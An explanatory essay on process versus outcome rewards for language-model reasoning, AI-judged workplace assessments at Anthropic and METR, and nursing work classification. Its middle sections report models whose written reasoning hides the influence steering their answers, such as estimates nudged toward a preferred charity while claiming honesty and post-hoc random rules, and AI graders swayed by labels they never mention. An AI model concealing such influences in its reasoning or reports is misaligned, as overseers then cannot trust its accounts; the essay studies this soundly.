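*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared process and outcome supervision on school-level word problems. Annotators read a model's solution beside a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions, and the researchers trained a language model to predict the labels.

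A model trained only on final answers got 23.5 percent of answers wrong, about the same as one trained to imitate human-written solutions (22.3 percent). The difference in reasoning was larger, with faulty steps in 12.4 percent of the correct-answer solutions from the best model trained only on final answers, compared with 3.8 percent for a model trained with a process reward model. These figures are rough, since the 12.4 percent fell to 2.1 percent if both annotators had to see a fault and rose to 22.8 percent if one was enough.

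Under this scheme, a correct step that relied on an unstated idea still counted as correct. The annotators gave the idea no extra credit, but they had no reason to mark the step down for leaving it out.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels on harder competition problems and found that process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision there. Their labelers could also rate a step as neutral, so even a written plan might not earn credit. For example, one solution began with a plan to find the largest number that divides two others, and this step received a neutral rating because it was not wrong but made no progress.

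Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, generated them automatically. They cut a solution off after a step, had a model called the completer finish it eight times, and compared the results with the known answer:

score of a step = completions that reach the right answer / all completions

The grader was trained with a simpler rule that labels a step good if any completion succeeds. Using this grader to reward a small model, Mistral-7B, after every step raised its accuracy on school-level problems from 77.9 to 84.1 percent, compared with 81.8 percent when a reward model scored only whole solutions.

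*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduced the computation needed to label steps by using binary search to find the first error. If any completion from the midpoint of a solution reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the second half. Otherwise, it moves to the first half.

Such labels measure how well the completer can continue from the text so far, which *SCAN* (2025) identifies as the main reason the labels misjudge steps. A capable completer may recover from a false step, making the step look good, while a weak one may fail after a correct step, making it look bad. Terse solutions are particularly at risk because the next move may depend on an idea that the writer had but did not state. If the completer does not find that idea, the writer's step is scored lower.

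### What developers use in 2026

Much current training has returned to rewarding final outcomes. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, a model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt earns credit based on how its score compares with the group's average. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below, before any rescaling. Every word in an attempt receives the same credit.

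*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that checking answers with a program is appealing because it is less opaque than a learned judge and harder to game. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that a process reward model may favour steps that only look plausible, so training could make a model sound correct while becoming less reliable.

Step grading is still used in several forms, often alongside outcome rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) combines the two within GRPO. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a grader on steps that formal proof software has checked, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains one from final results alone. Other graders write a rationale before each verdict, an approach that *PRO-Step* (2026) extends to answers based on retrieved documents. For agents that act over many turns, some methods compare attempts that passed through the same state.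 *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) instead uses a general-purpose model, with no special training, to estimate the probability that a step was good.

All of these methods assign credit to something stored, such as a line of text, an action or a state. This leaves open how they assign credit when the useful thought is not stored.

### Where the credit lands

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued that a step should earn the change it makes in the chance of success:

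credit for a step = chance of success after it − chance of success before it

Earlier automatic methods scored each step by the chance of success after it. A step that lowered that chance by 0.05 could therefore score higher than one that raised it by 0.20, only because it started from a better position.

Suppose a model has to find how many three-digit numbers contain at least one 7. The quick method is to count the numbers without a 7 and subtract that from the total. The model writes three lines, and a separate completer, which sees only the text, estimates the chance of success after each line. The chances here are invented.

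| Latest line | Chance of success | Credit for the line |
|---|---|---|
| (only the problem) | 0.35 | – |
| There are 900 three-digit numbers. | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Of these, 8 × 9 × 9 = 648 contain no 7. | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| The answer is 900 − 648 = 252. | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The idea of subtracting must have come before the line about 648, and probably before the line about 900, since anyone planning to count the sevens directly would hardly need the total. But the text doesn't state the plan, and the completer often fails to infer it from the line about 900, so that line gets only 0.05. The line about 648 gets 0.3 because it is the first to reveal the plan.

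The credits add up to 0.65, the final result of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.35. The total would be the same wherever the idea came, so the solution as a whole loses no credit. The only error is in how the credit is divided among the lines.

The division of credit also depends on the completer. A very strong one would think of subtracting on its own, so its chance of success would be close to 1 throughout and no line would earn much credit. Setlur and colleagues show that neither such a model nor a very weak one, which fails from everywhere, can distinguish good steps from useless ones. The most useful completers succeed after good steps and fail after bad ones, and they can be weaker than the model in training. With such completers, adding step credit to outcome rewards made training five to six times more sample-efficient and raised accuracy by more than 6 percent.

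If the completer is the model that wrote the solution, an earlier step may get more of the credit. A standard language model has no private memory, and it can recompute anything it carries forward by rereading the text so far. If reading the line about 900 reliably leads it to plan a subtraction, its own completions will subtract too. The chance of success after that line might then be 0.65 instead of 0.4, leaving only 0.05 for the line about 648. A person, by contrast, can remember an idea that no reader could reconstruct from the page.

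Cruder labels would almost always miss the change. When each completion has a 0.4 chance of success, at least one of eight succeeds 98 percent of the time, so the rule that Wang and colleagues used in training would almost always label both lines good. Even the share of successful completions is noisy. With eight completions at each point, the measured gain has a standard deviation of about 0.24, nearly as large as the true gain of 0.3.

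### Does the reward reach the unwritten thought?

Rewarding written words can teach reasoning that is never written down, because training makes those words more likely by adjusting the internal weights that produced them. The model wrote "contain no 7" because it had chosen to subtract, so the reward also strengthens the computation behind that choice, including work the model did while processing earlier lines. Putting the credit on a nearby line is therefore a less serious problem than it would be if training changed only that line.

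Setlur and colleagues also prove that if developers measure progress by the trained model's own chance of success, adding step credit leads to the same training update as using the outcome reward alone. That kind of step credit accounts for unwritten reasoning no less than outcome supervision does, so the claim that process supervision cannot account for it is too strong as a general rule.

The defence has limits. A model might remember the answer 252 from its training data and write three lines that lead up to it. If the text is identical, the reward strengthens the recall just as it would have strengthened the insight. The reward also does not reinforce a contribution from outside the computation that produced the graded text. If a second AI agent had suggested subtracting, in a message that the developers left out of training, the reward would train only the agent that wrote the solution.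 In the corridor example, rewarding the colleague's one-line change does not encourage the engineer to give warnings.

A grader does the most damage when it marks down a correct line because it can't tell where the line came from, since training then weakens the good computation that produced it. A completer that can't follow a terse solution makes this mistake, and so might a human or AI judge who expects every inference to be written down.

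Outcome supervision avoids the mistake of giving unwritten reasoning no credit. Suppose a model sometimes makes an unwritten check that catches arithmetic errors and raises its success rate from 50 to 60 percent. Attempts that include the check succeed more often, so training on outcomes makes the check more common even though nobody sees it.

This works only if the evaluator can see the outcome. A program can verify that the answer is 252, but in the NumPy example the evaluator could not tell a quiet success from no attempt. The outcomes within a group must also vary. Under GRPO, if all eight attempts succeed, each attempt's reward equals the group average and none gets credit, so a precaution gets no credit unless some attempts fail.

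Small benefits are hard to learn from even when outcomes are visible. A researcher would need about 9,800 attempts with a silent check, and as many without, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 percent significance level, that the check raises success from 50 to 52 percent. Training does not have to pass a significance test, but the same noise affects it. Outcome rewards also strengthen anything that raises the score, including use of the forbidden tool in Li and colleagues' experiment.

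Developers can apply step credit to reasoning that contains no words. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) used COCONUT, a model that reasons in lists of numbers instead of sentences. The researchers treated each list as a step, sampled completions from it and trained graders on the results. Using the graders to choose among answers brought modest gains, well short of what perfect choices would have achieved. Step credit thus needs a stored state from which the model can continue, even if a person can't read it. The experiment doesn't show how to credit reasoning that was not stored.

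### What written reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test whether written reasoning is complete by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in prompts and found that models could follow a hint without acknowledging it in their reasoning. Newer models often ignore such hints, so the test is less informative for them.

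*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) used the models' own preferences instead of hints. In one task, the user asked for an estimate, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise, or the other way round. The threshold was the model's median answer when the user didn't mention a bet, so an unbiased model's estimates should have sent money to the good cause about half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 percent of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 did so 58 percent of the time.

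The models differed in how much they disclosed. Qwen and Gemini models often wrote that they were aiming for the good cause, while Claude models tended to write that they were ignoring the bet. In one case, the good cause required an estimate below 40 million, and Claude Opus 4.6 revised its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million while insisting that it was giving an honest answer. A grader checking each line would find mostly reasonable assumptions and correct multiplication. For closed models, Betley and colleagues mainly read summaries of the reasoning, but they also examined Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning, which almost never acknowledged the influence.

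In another task, every written step can be valid while the reason for the choice is missing. Models had to pick randomly between two leisure activities and could read a clock to get a random number. Claude Opus 4.7, which had rated climbing Mount Baldy far above bottle service at a nightclub, chose its rule after reading the clock. It let an even number mean the first option when this selected the mountain, but used a different rule when that one would have selected the nightclub. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between how highly it had rated an activity and how often it picked it was 0.82 without a tool, 0.53 with the clock and 0.14 with a coin flip. A coin flip leaves less room to choose a rule after seeing the result.

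Betley and colleagues also tested AI agents as graders. Each agent received a file of ten questions with four answers each, and had to pick the best answer to each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all the answers, but the file randomly attributed them to Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. An agent that ignored the labels would have chosen each label 25 percent of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37 percent of cases and answers labelled GPT-4o in 26 percent. All three agents favoured answers attributed to the more capable models. On everyday requests, the bias disappeared in both agents that were told to load only the questions and answers, which confirms that the labels had caused it.

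The three agents each graded 250 files of proofs and 250 of everyday requests, which produced 1,500 visible work logs. An AI judge found no mention of possible bias in any of them, and no case where an agent gave a label as a reason for a choice. The labels appeared in some logs, for example in descriptions of the file, but the judge was told not to count this. The published examples are brief progress notes, such as a statement that the agent had picked the strongest proofs. The judge did not read the agents' private reasoning or tool use, so the result shows only that visible logs can omit an important influence, which may still have appeared in the agents' reasoning.

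All of these omissions would lead an evaluator to overrate the work, because the unrecorded influence made it worse. The examples are all of this kind partly because a bias is easy to plant and measure. The experiments show that a record can look sound and still leave out what determined the answer. They did not measure how often models leave out a good idea, or test whether graders would then give them too little credit.

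### Do step rewards favour longer or more explicit reasoning?

If unwritten thoughts receive less credit than written ones, training might teach models to write more. Whether it does depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose a grader scores every step 0.9, and a model can solve a problem in five steps or spread the same work over ten.

| How the trainer combines the scores | Five steps | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
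| Adds them up | 4.5 | 9 |
| Multiplies them | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Takes the lowest | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Adding the step scores rewards longer solutions, while multiplying them penalises length. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct. Adding these logarithms ranks solutions in the same order as multiplying the probabilities, so it favours fewer steps. Taking the lowest score removes the incentive to pad, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* cites evidence that this substantially reduces reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing better work. Total credit for progress also doesn't depend on the number of steps. If a model splits the step from 0.4 to 0.7 at 0.55, each half gets 0.15, for the same total of 0.3.

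Graders can also be biased towards longer steps. *CoLD* (2025) found that process reward models scored longer versions of a step higher even when the content and correctness were identical. Since only the wording differed, this is good evidence of a bias towards length itself. The proposed corrections include subtracting a penalty proportional to length and training a second model to estimate the bias and remove it.

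*LUCID* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for GPT-5-mini, a general model used to rate steps. For steps of up to 200 characters, the share it rated as correct was 7 to 10 percentage points below the true share. For longer steps, the gap was 30 points. But long steps tend to come late in a solution and contain calculations, and GPT-5-mini underrated late steps and calculations too. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of length and could be consistent with *CoLD*, which held content fixed. It does show that writing more can bring less credit. The largest gap, 44 points, was for steps near the end that restated earlier material.

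Explicitness is separate from length. *PAPO* (2026) compared a model trained with process rewards to one trained on outcomes alone, using competition problems that both had solved. The model trained with process rewards wrote out a check of its answer on 47.7 percent of these problems, and the other did so on 22.7 percent. In one problem, both correctly found x = 9. The outcome-trained model stopped there, while the other substituted 9 into the original equation to confirm it. Solutions with such checks had received higher process scores, so training made the checks more common.

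Both models already answered these problems correctly, so the written checks did not improve the final answers, though *PAPO* presents writing them as a disciplined habit that makes answers more reliable. The checks would be a mild case of overjustification if the extra text burdened the user more than it reassured them. It is also unclear from the count whether the outcome-trained model verified less or only wrote less about it. A different grader might discourage the habit, since *LUCID* found that GPT-5-mini underrated checks that came late in a solution, where the results to verify were more complex.

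## What do AI-run performance assessments miss?

A company can use an AI judge to grade a year of someone's work, much as a developer uses one to grade a solution. The judge reads messages, documents and code, then either drafts a review for a manager to edit or sets the score itself. If the judge sets the score, it can reflect only what the judge read, whereas a manager editing a draft can add something overheard in the corridor.

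In one 2026 assessment, Claude helped estimate how much of Anthropic's research was led by AI. In another, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used an AI judge to estimate how much time its staff saved by coding with AI. Both had to separate a person's contribution from an AI's, as a reviewer must with any employee who works with AI agents. However, both rated work rather than people, and neither set anyone's pay.

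### Anthropic's research automation index

The index appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). For each week of July, Claude read internal documents and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, for a fifth of the staff. It listed about 15,000 tasks, grouped them into 542 categories and helped rate each category by how much of the work Claude does.

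In the report's headline result, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development. According to Park's Korean-language summary of the report (2026), Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 percent of the work, including the part it leads, and does none of the work fully autonomously. Claude therefore takes part in roughly two thirds of the work without leading it.

Claude's share of the credit depends heavily on what an assessment counts. Anthropic had already reported that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its software. An assessment based on lines of code would give Claude most of the credit, while one based on who leads the work gives it about a quarter. Both can be right, since an engineer can decide what to build and reject two bad designs without writing any code.

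Grouping the tasks also loses information, because each category gets a single rating but contains about 28 tasks on average. If Claude leads 20 routine repairs in a category, a rating of "leads" doesn't show that people lead the category's eight hardest tasks.

Claude also helped rate its own contribution. Betley and colleagues found that AI graders favoured answers labelled as the work of more capable models. That doesn't show that Claude favours itself in the index, but it is a reason to want a different judge. According to Park's summary, outside verification would need, among other things, checks of the judge by a third party or another company's model.

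### If the list is incomplete

The 26 percent is a share of the work that Claude found. Suppose the list covers a share c of all the research work, and Claude leads a share u of the work that the list leaves out. The true figure is then

true share = c × 26% + (1 − c) × u

Nobody outside the company knows c or u, so the values in this table are invented to show how much they matter.

| Share of the work on the list | Claude leads none of the rest | Claude leads half of the rest | Claude leads all of the rest |
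|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 24.7% | 27.2% | 29.7% |
| 80% | 20.8% | 30.8% | 40.8% |
| 50% | 13% | 38% | 63% |

The headline figure would be roughly right if the list were nearly complete, no matter who did the missing work. But if the list covers only half of the work, the true share could be anywhere from 13 to 63 percent. Reading every employee's messages, rather than the messages of only a fifth of employees, would not narrow that range, because conversations nobody wrote down would still be missing.

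We have reason to expect that both kinds of work are missing. *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company's staff are spending more time in meetings. Some meetings produce notes, but others leave only a calendar entry. If staff decide in one of those to abandon an experiment, the only sign in Slack may be that messages about it stop. Humans do most of this work, so leaving it out would make Claude's share look too large.

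The agents, meanwhile, write a great deal. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that agents take part in Slack conversations and schedule meetings. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. An agent that posts its results in a channel leaves a record where Claude looked for tasks.

But much of an agent's help happens in a session with one employee. If the employee then posts "found the cause of the crash, fix is in", without mentioning that Claude found it, a judge reading Slack would probably credit the employee, and the index would then understate Claude's share. Which error is larger depends on how often employees name the agent in their messages, and readers can't tell which it is from the headline figure.

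### Why agreement does not show completeness

Anthropic found that Claude's ratings were identical to employees' ratings 59 percent of the time, whereas two employees gave the same rating only 35 percent of the time. This might suggest that Claude judges the work better than the people who do it.

A judge that only predicted the most common opinion would produce similar figures. Suppose that 59 percent of employees would give any task its most common rating and the others would be spread across the rest of the scale. A judge that always gives the most common rating then matches a random employee 59 percent of the time. Two random employees both give that rating about 35 percent of the time (0.59 × 0.59), and they occasionally agree on another rating. So the comparison is good evidence that Claude's ratings are not eccentric, but it doesn't show that they are more accurate than an employee's.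 If most employees overlook the same thing, a judge that predicts their opinion will overlook it as well.

Agreement on ratings also can't reveal a missing task, because people and models can only compare ratings of tasks already on the list. Even if they agreed on every rating, the list could leave out most of the work. Suppose a company's staff complete 1,000 tasks in a month and 400 of them leave no written record. The judge lists the other 600, and its ratings match employees' on 354 of these, or 59 percent. If the company then loses half of its records at random, the judge lists 300 tasks and matches employees on about 177, which is still 59 percent, although the list now covers 30 percent of the work instead of 60 percent.

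The 100 percent coverage figure in Anthropic's report means that all actions by the company's agents pass through a monitoring system. It comes from a separate measurement of how the company oversees those agents, and it does not measure how complete the list of research tasks is.

### How to test the list

Measuring coverage requires a second list that does not come from the same records. One way is to have a few dozen employees keep a work diary for a week, without seeing Claude's list, and then count how many of their entries appear on it. If 70 of 100 entries do, Claude's list covers about 70 percent of the work that people think to write down.

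Diaries have gaps too. The AI researchers Diana Forsythe studied, for example, would have left out their meetings. An observer who sat with the team for a week, as Julian Orr did with photocopier technicians, would catch some of what the diaries missed, but this would take much more effort.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built its own list of AI research tasks from the literature and brainstorming. Such a list can include work that nobody posts about, such as deciding which of two promising experiments to drop. But it will omit tasks that nobody thinks of as research, and it can't show how much time a particular company spends on each task. It could fail in the same way as the standard call that designers imagined for the telephone operators Michael Muller studied.

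The two kinds of list are therefore more useful together. If a task on Epoch's list matches none of Anthropic's 542 categories, either Anthropic's staff don't do it or they do it without writing about it, and someone can ask them which. The brainstorming missed any task that appears only in Anthropic's categories. Even a large overlap wouldn't show that the lists are complete, because both methods may miss the same informal work. For example, a word of advice that saves a colleague a week is unlikely to appear in a research paper or a Slack channel.

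Asking staff for an overall estimate takes less effort but gives weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and concluded that the company's survey of staff about their use of AI models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Diary entries about particular tasks avoid some of these problems, because people report what they did and don't have to judge how much AI changed it.

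### An outside check on the result

Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor measures like the index. An assessment METR published in November 2026 shows what outsiders can learn with unusual access. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that much of the speedup came from AI assistance.

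Measuring the pace of progress captures unrecorded contributions by people and by AI, which a list of tasks can miss. If an unrecorded conversation leads to a better model, the model's test results improve. Like other outcome measures, though, the pace of progress doesn't show who contributed what. Hiring more researchers, buying more computing power and using better agents could all raise it, so METR had to rely on other evidence to attribute much of the increase to AI.

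Readers can check only part of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's estimate of the pace also measures something different from the index, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 26 percent figure.

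Other measures don't require deciding who did each task. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes tracking several, including how researchers spend their time and capital's share of spending on AI research. If a company spends a growing share of its budget on equipment and computing instead of salaries, that is evidence of automation, even if nobody has listed the tasks. The evidence is coarse, though, because a company might also buy more computing power to train larger models.

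### What transcripts of AI sessions leave out

METR's analysis of its own staff, published in February 2026, started from a different kind of record. It used 5,305 transcripts from January of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by seven technical employees. For each person and day, it calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

METR estimated the time with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and adding up those in which the employee typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if the employee was working with several agents. For the time without AI, one language model summarised the agent's side of each transcript, and another, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results.

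The factor ranged from about 1.5 for one employee to about 13 for another. METR treated it as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain, partly because the transcripts exclude everything people did without the agent. In its example, a researcher spends four hours coding with AI at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings at the normal speed. Without AI, the same work would have taken 4 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 20 hours instead of eight, so the overall gain is 2.5 times, not four.

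Coding transcripts can also miss help that AI gives with other work. Suppose the researcher spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed, two hours using a chatbot for background research at 12 times the normal speed, and two hours in meetings. The researcher would do 16 + 24 + 2 = 42 hours of work in eight hours, a speedup of 5.25 times, but the coding transcripts would show only the fourfold speedup. METR acknowledged this possibility but thought it unlikely for these seven people.

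Neither calculation measures what the meetings were worth. An hour of meeting counts as an hour of work, whether the participants repeated old arguments or discovered that the planned software was unnecessary. That discovery might save more time than the coding agent saved that day.

METR checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four employees estimated how long 26 of their own transcripts would have taken without AI, and one estimated another eight from the finished code changes and task descriptions. The judge's estimates were usually higher than the human ones, but typically within a factor of two or three. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83, which shows that the judge was fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, but a judge whose estimates were all double the human ones could still have a correlation of 1. When several employees estimated their overall time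 savings for particular days, all their figures were below the judge's.

This check has the same limit as Anthropic's comparison of ratings. It covers only work in the transcripts, or code that came out of them, so even a perfect result would not show how much of the employees' work the transcripts contained.

The judge also had to decide which tasks had succeeded, and its instructions were to count a task as a success if the user moved to a new topic without complaint. METR found that it also tended to count tasks as successful when users simply left a session. The judge read each transcript in isolation, so if an employee gave up and tried again in a new session, it could count the same work twice. These errors favour the agent, and they resemble treating the users in Potts and Sudhof's study as satisfied because they didn't object.

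### Work that exists because of the agents

METR told the judge to assign zero minutes to any work on setting up the agents, even if the work succeeded. This covered writing their standing instructions, configuring them and building systems to coordinate several at once. The rule makes sense for METR's purpose, because an engineer working without AI would not need to do any of this. If it counted as output, AI would look more helpful the more setup it needed.

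Applying the same rule to employee reviews would be a serious mistake. Suppose one engineer spends two hours writing instructions that stop the team's agents from breaking the payment service, then two hours on a feature that would have taken eight hours without AI. If all four hours count as time with AI, her factor is 8 / 4 = 2. A colleague who uses her instructions and builds a similar feature in two hours gets 8 / 2 = 4. The judge would rate him as twice as fast, and part of the difference would come from her work.

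Such work is becoming more common, at least at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention now limits how much the company can get from its agents. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", such as monitoring the agents' progress and building tools that show what they are doing. This is a new form of articulation work. Some of it leaves good records, such as the code for a monitoring tool, but a reviewer who sees that code could still undervalue it by counting only finished features.

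Careful reading leaves much less of a record. Suppose two employees each spend two hours typing instructions to agents and produce work that would have taken eight hours without AI. One of them also spends two hours reading the agents' output and finds nothing wrong. If she types nothing while reading, METR's measure leaves out those two hours, and both employees get a factor of four. If the company starts recording reading time, her factor falls to two, and she looks half as productive as the colleague who checked nothing, unless the evaluator also knows how likely the agents were to make a mistake and how much harm it would have done.

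### Who gets the credit?

In another version of the payment service example, the engineer doesn't know the right number of connections. She tells her colleague in the corridor only that the limit looks low. He asks Claude about it in a private session, and Claude studies last month's traffic and recommends 500. He then changes the file. An evaluator's knowledge of these events depends on which records it reads.

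| Record | Engineer's warning | Colleague's question | Claude's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of code changes | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Transcript of the session | Missing | Visible | Visible |
| Colleague's Slack message, "Claude caught a bad limit" | Missing | Missing | Mentioned |
| Interview with the colleague | Probably mentioned | Probably mentioned | Probably mentioned |

A judge that reads only the history of changes credits the colleague with all the work, including Claude's. If it also reads the transcript, it can credit Claude's work, but it will probably credit the colleague with spotting the problem. The Slack message leaves out both people. Combining all three records would still leave out the engineer, without whom nobody would have asked the question.

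This doesn't show that records generally favour AI over people. Agents that work in text tend to leave fuller traces than people do, but companies may store those traces outside the records the judge reviews. An assessment based on agent transcripts is likely to miss human work, while one based on code changes or employees' own reports can miss the agent's. The index and METR's analysis drew on different records, so their errors about the same person may differ.

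Even a full record of who did what would not show how much difference the AI made. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs" because having AI changes which work a company does. Suppose people complete 74 tasks a month, and then agents add 26 that nobody would otherwise have done. The agents now do 26 percent of the tasks, although people do as much as before and the extra tasks may be worth little.

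METR found signs in its own transcripts that some work done with AI would not otherwise have been done. One employee judged that 3.5 of eight code changes would not have been made without AI. Those changes made up about 47 percent of the time the employee thought all eight would have taken by hand. METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which 27 percent of Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have happened. Some of that extra work may be valuable. An agent might run a tedious safety check that people had always skipped, and if the check prevents an outage, a count of tasks will understate the agent's contribution rather than overstate it.

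## Does recording more of the work solve the problem?

If reviewers undervalue work because nobody wrote it down, employers can ask people to write more down. Nurses have tried this on a large scale. In 1992, a team in Iowa published the Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC), a standard list of names for the things nurses do. Nurses choose from the list when they plan or document care, and the hospital's computers can then count their choices.

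Nurses had always kept notes, but *Classifying Nursing Work* (Bowker, Star and Spasser, 2001) cites a 1990 textbook on medical records which said that some hospitals removed these notes from a patient's file after discharge, stored them somewhere less accessible until the legal time limit had passed, and then destroyed them. Accountants often included the cost of nursing in the price of the room, and doctors thought the notes had no value for research.

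### Giving nurses' work a name

The original list contained 336 interventions, sorted into 26 classes and six broader domains. Each intervention has a label, a definition, a set of activities and a short reading list. For example, "Epidural Analgesia Administration" means preparing narcotic painkillers and delivering them into the space around the spinal cord. "Cough Enhancement" groups activities that help a patient breathe.

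The team wanted hospitals to compare nursing across wards, study its results and work out its cost. When nurses filled in for physical therapists at weekends, the payment could go to the physical therapy department or to the hospital in general, but a code for the treatment would show that a nurse had given it. The team also hoped a scientific vocabulary would raise the profession's standing and protect it when hospitals reorganised. Bowker and colleagues agree that work missing from a hospital's information systems is at a huge disadvantage. However, they studied how the designers built the list, not whether hospitals that used it went on to pay or staff nursing better.

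Some acts were hard to code. NIC includes humor as an intervention, with 15 activities, such as finding out what kind of joke a patient enjoys. But a nurse usually jokes while doing something else, so the humor doesn't take up separate time, and it is unclear whether a sarcastic remark should count. Very simple acts caused a different problem, because experienced nurses found it insulting to read that they should shake down a thermometer, though a beginner might need to be told.

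The team also left out some work to protect the profession's image. Published research supported leech therapy, but the team feared that critics would mock it and added it only in the second edition. They left administrative work out of the first two editions because they thought it more urgent to present nursing as hands-on clinical care. They included "culture brokerage", a form of help for patients from other cultures, only after a team member had described it in the research literature as something nurses already did.

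Once a hospital uses such a list, the list's omissions can be as hard to notice as the telephone operators' problem-solving was. Bowker and colleagues point out that showing that the list leaves something out requires records of the missing work, but the records contain only work that the list has categories for.

### How much detail is safe?

The designers knew that a detailed record could also be used against nurses. If managers could see nursing as a set of separate tasks, they might give the "unskilled" ones to cheaper staff and monitor the rest more closely. The designers therefore fixed the names and definitions of interventions but left the activities within them flexible, so each nurse could decide how to do the work.

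NIC's designers protected nurses' judgment by keeping it out of the record, accepting less credit for individual skill in return for more discretion. A reviewer can see that two nurses each carried out "Cough Enhancement", but not that one of them noticed the patient was too frightened to breathe deeply and calmed him first. More detailed codes might reveal her skill, but they would also let managers hold her to a script.

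### What happened on the wards

In *Standardisation of work*, Ellingsen, Monteiro and Munkvold (2007) studied a Norwegian hospital ward for elderly psychiatric patients that had begun using electronic care plans. Nurses built each plan by choosing from 167 standard diagnoses and the 514 interventions then in NIC. Staff largely considered the system a success. A night nurse who covered four wards could open a plan and see a patient's main problems at once, and staff no longer had to read everything aloud in meetings.

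The plans also created new work that nobody coded. Nurses had to click through many windows to find a suitable category, and sometimes settled for the closest one. The categories were often too broad to guide anyone, so nurses added notes in their own words, such as specifying verbal threats after "Risk for violence against others". In one plan, six of the 11 diagnoses had such additions. A nurse who wanted colleagues to treat a patient's anxiety as urgent moved it to the top of the list, because the system gave her no other way to show urgency.

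The project's leaders wanted nurses to use their daily reports only for departures from the plan. Nurses would write less, but an empty report would be ambiguous, as silence was in the NumPy example. It could mean that the nurse had done everything in the plan or had been too busy to do it or write about it. *Capabilities of computerized decision support systems supporting the nursing process* (2025), a review of hospital software, notes that nurses who are short of time often skip non-urgent planned care. An evaluator who treated the plan as a list of completed work would then credit nurses with care they had not given.

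In practice, nurses on the Norwegian ward often repeated the plan in their reports, because staff read the reports aloud at shift changes but not the plans. The plan was for nurses only, but other professions also used the reports. A psychologist referred to them when writing his or her own, and a physiotherapist had added remarks to the older paper version. Ellingsen and colleagues argue that relying more on the plan would make nursing more visible but weaken this cooperation between professions. Their evidence comes mainly from one ward. The department's other three wards were reluctant to use the plans, and the hospital's head nurses decided not to extend the codes at that time.

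Staff also began to use the ward's plans to judge how many people a patient's care required, which the designers had not intended. A project leader reminded one nurse to enter that her patient required one-to-one attention. Using the plans this way could help nurses justify more staff, but it also meant that managers were using clinical notes to control resources.

### Do the codes measure the work?

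Each NIC intervention has an estimated duration, from 15 minutes or less to more than an hour. In principle, a hospital could add these up to find a nurse's workload. Rodríguez-Suárez, Rodríguez-Álvaro and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Nursing Interventions Classification and Nurses' Workloads*, looked for evidence that this works. They found only eight studies, mostly descriptive and small in scope, and judged the results inconclusive.

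The estimates can err in either direction. According to the review's breakdown for an American orthopaedic unit, nurses completed 22 of 42 interventions faster than estimated, 9 more slowly and 11 in about the expected time. The review's overall totals for the unit do not match this breakdown, but it also describes the nurses' times as substantially shorter than NIC's. Nurses in a specialised unit may be quick at work they do every day, so a workload based on the standard times would credit them with more hours than they spent.

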